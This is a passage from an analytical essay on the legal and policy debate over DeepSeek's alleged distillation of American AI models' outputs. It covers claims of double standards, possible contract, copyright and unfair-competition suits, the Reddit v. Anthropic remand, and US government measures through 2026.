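Training on other companies' outputs was common before anyone accused DeepSeek of it. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that there is a double standard, because Stanford trained Alpaca and Berkeley trained Vicuna on outputs from OpenAI's models. It also mentions Composer 2, which the American company behind the coding tool Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That comparison is weaker, because Moonshot had released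 K2.5 openly and Cursor didn't need false accounts to get it.

Companies had also done little to enforce their terms. In 2024, Henderson and Lemley found that model developers had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or a court order over a breach. According to Interconnects, nobody took action against the smaller model builders who trained on API outputs. If most developers ignored these terms, DeepSeek would have gained less of an unfair advantage by ignoring them too.

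The American companies can reasonably answer that Alpaca and Vicuna were small research models that posed little threat to OpenAI's business, and that a company can tolerate minor breaches and still object to large ones. A company may also have little reason to sue a defendant in China. Variant thinks Anthropic would have strong claims against Chinese developers that used false accounts, but calls them "a right without a remedy" because Anthropic could rarely enforce a judgment there. Henderson and Lemley suspect that companies also held back from suing because they might lose. The reason matters for fairness, since a company that can't enforce a judgment may still have a good claim.

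### What DeepSeek gave back

Fudan University cites the design of DeepSeek's models as evidence that DeepSeek made innovations of its own. DeepSeek published its methods and weights, so even if it learned from American models, American companies have been able to use and learn from its work too.

This exchange makes it harder to portray DeepSeek as only taking from others, but it doesn't compensate Anthropic or OpenAI for the outputs of Claude or ChatGPT. Neither company agreed to it, and DeepSeek's publications benefit everyone. Free weights also draw customers away from the companies whose models DeepSeek allegedly distilled, which is part of Just Security's complaint. And DeepSeek has not published its training data, which would contain any outputs from American models.

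DeepSeek's published methods limit what critics can call unfair, because any advantage from its own architecture is legitimate even if it distilled American models.

### Contract, copyright and unfair competition

The word "unfair" covers several legal claims: breach of contract (breaking a promise), copyright infringement (copying a protected work without permission), and unfair competition, which in this dispute means gaining business by wrongful methods such as deception. An American company could also sue over unauthorised access to its computers or theft of trade secrets.

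| Claim | What the company would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | DeepSeek agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss | DeepSeek may have bought outputs through resellers, and copyright law may override the ban on training |
| Copyright infringement | DeepSeek copied a work that the company owns | AI outputs probably have no copyright |
| Unfair competition or unjust enrichment | DeepSeek benefited through wrongful conduct | The conduct must involve more than copying |
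| Unauthorised computer access | DeepSeek returned after the company had revoked its access | The company must show at least $5,000 in losses, and courts disagree about which losses count |
| Theft of trade secrets | DeepSeek used improper means to obtain a secret | Courts have not established that a model's outputs can stand in for the secrets behind it |

The size of DeepSeek's gain would matter more for some of these claims than for others. A claim for unjust enrichment is about a benefit unfairly obtained, so the court would need to know what the outputs were worth. A contract claim requires a loss to the company that made the contract. That loss could be larger or smaller than DeepSeek's gain, depending on how many customers DeepSeek took.

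How DeepSeek obtained the outputs would also matter. Harvard Law Today's *DeepSeek, ChatGPT, and the global fight for technological supremacy* distinguishes between sending ChatGPT rapid queries and training on collections of its answers that were openly available online. According to the article, rapid querying could provide a basis for legal action without being espionage or theft of trade secrets. If DeepSeek bought from a reseller, it might have made no agreement with Anthropic, so Anthropic would have to show that DeepSeek and the reseller acted together. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, and if so, it may not have to show this for those accounts.

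Contract claims are also vulnerable because American federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social network X sued a company that had collected its users' posts. A federal court ruled that copyright law overrode X's claim over the copying and sale of the posts. X did not own them, and the court objected to X using its terms to create a "private copyright system". Anthropic could face the same objection, because it gives users any rights it has in Claude's outputs but forbids them to train competing models on the text.

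A later decision is more encouraging for companies that object to distillation, although Anthropic lost. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* reported that, after Reddit sued it in state court, Anthropic argued there was "no qualitative difference" between Reddit's claims and copyright claims. On 30 March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court. She found that each claim had an extra element that made it different from copyright infringement, according to Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act*. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic, PBC* (2026) explains that the extra element for unjust enrichment was the alleged bypassing of technical safeguards.

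Anthropic could rely on the same reasoning against DeepSeek, especially for the rules about accounts and access. But that would contradict the position it took against Reddit. And the ruling decided only which court should hear the case, not whether Anthropic had done anything wrong.

### Courts and regulators by late 2026

No court appears to have ruled on whether DeepSeek or any other AI company acted unlawfully by training on a competitor's outputs. Decisions about books, web scraping and database access suggest how a court might reason, but none settles the question.

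The US government has made accusations of distillation but has not imposed a penalty for it. In its April 2026 memorandum, the White House promised to "explore a range of measures" against foreign companies, and the security agencies' advisory in September was a warning, not a legal judgment. The Commerce Department can restrict exports of American goods and technology to a company by adding it to the Entity List. In June, Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reported that Washington had held off adding DeepSeek while it weighed the risks to trade.

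The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (July 2026) supported the bill's aim but called for changes to protect legitimate research. It argued that existing laws on hacking and trade secrets were probably not enough to stop large state-affiliated campaigns.

The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible for extraction attacks, create a public list of them and authorise sanctions. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says the public record does not yet show how much each company depends on distillation, and expects the required reports to examine this. But the president could impose the sanctions without any finding about how much a company had gained.
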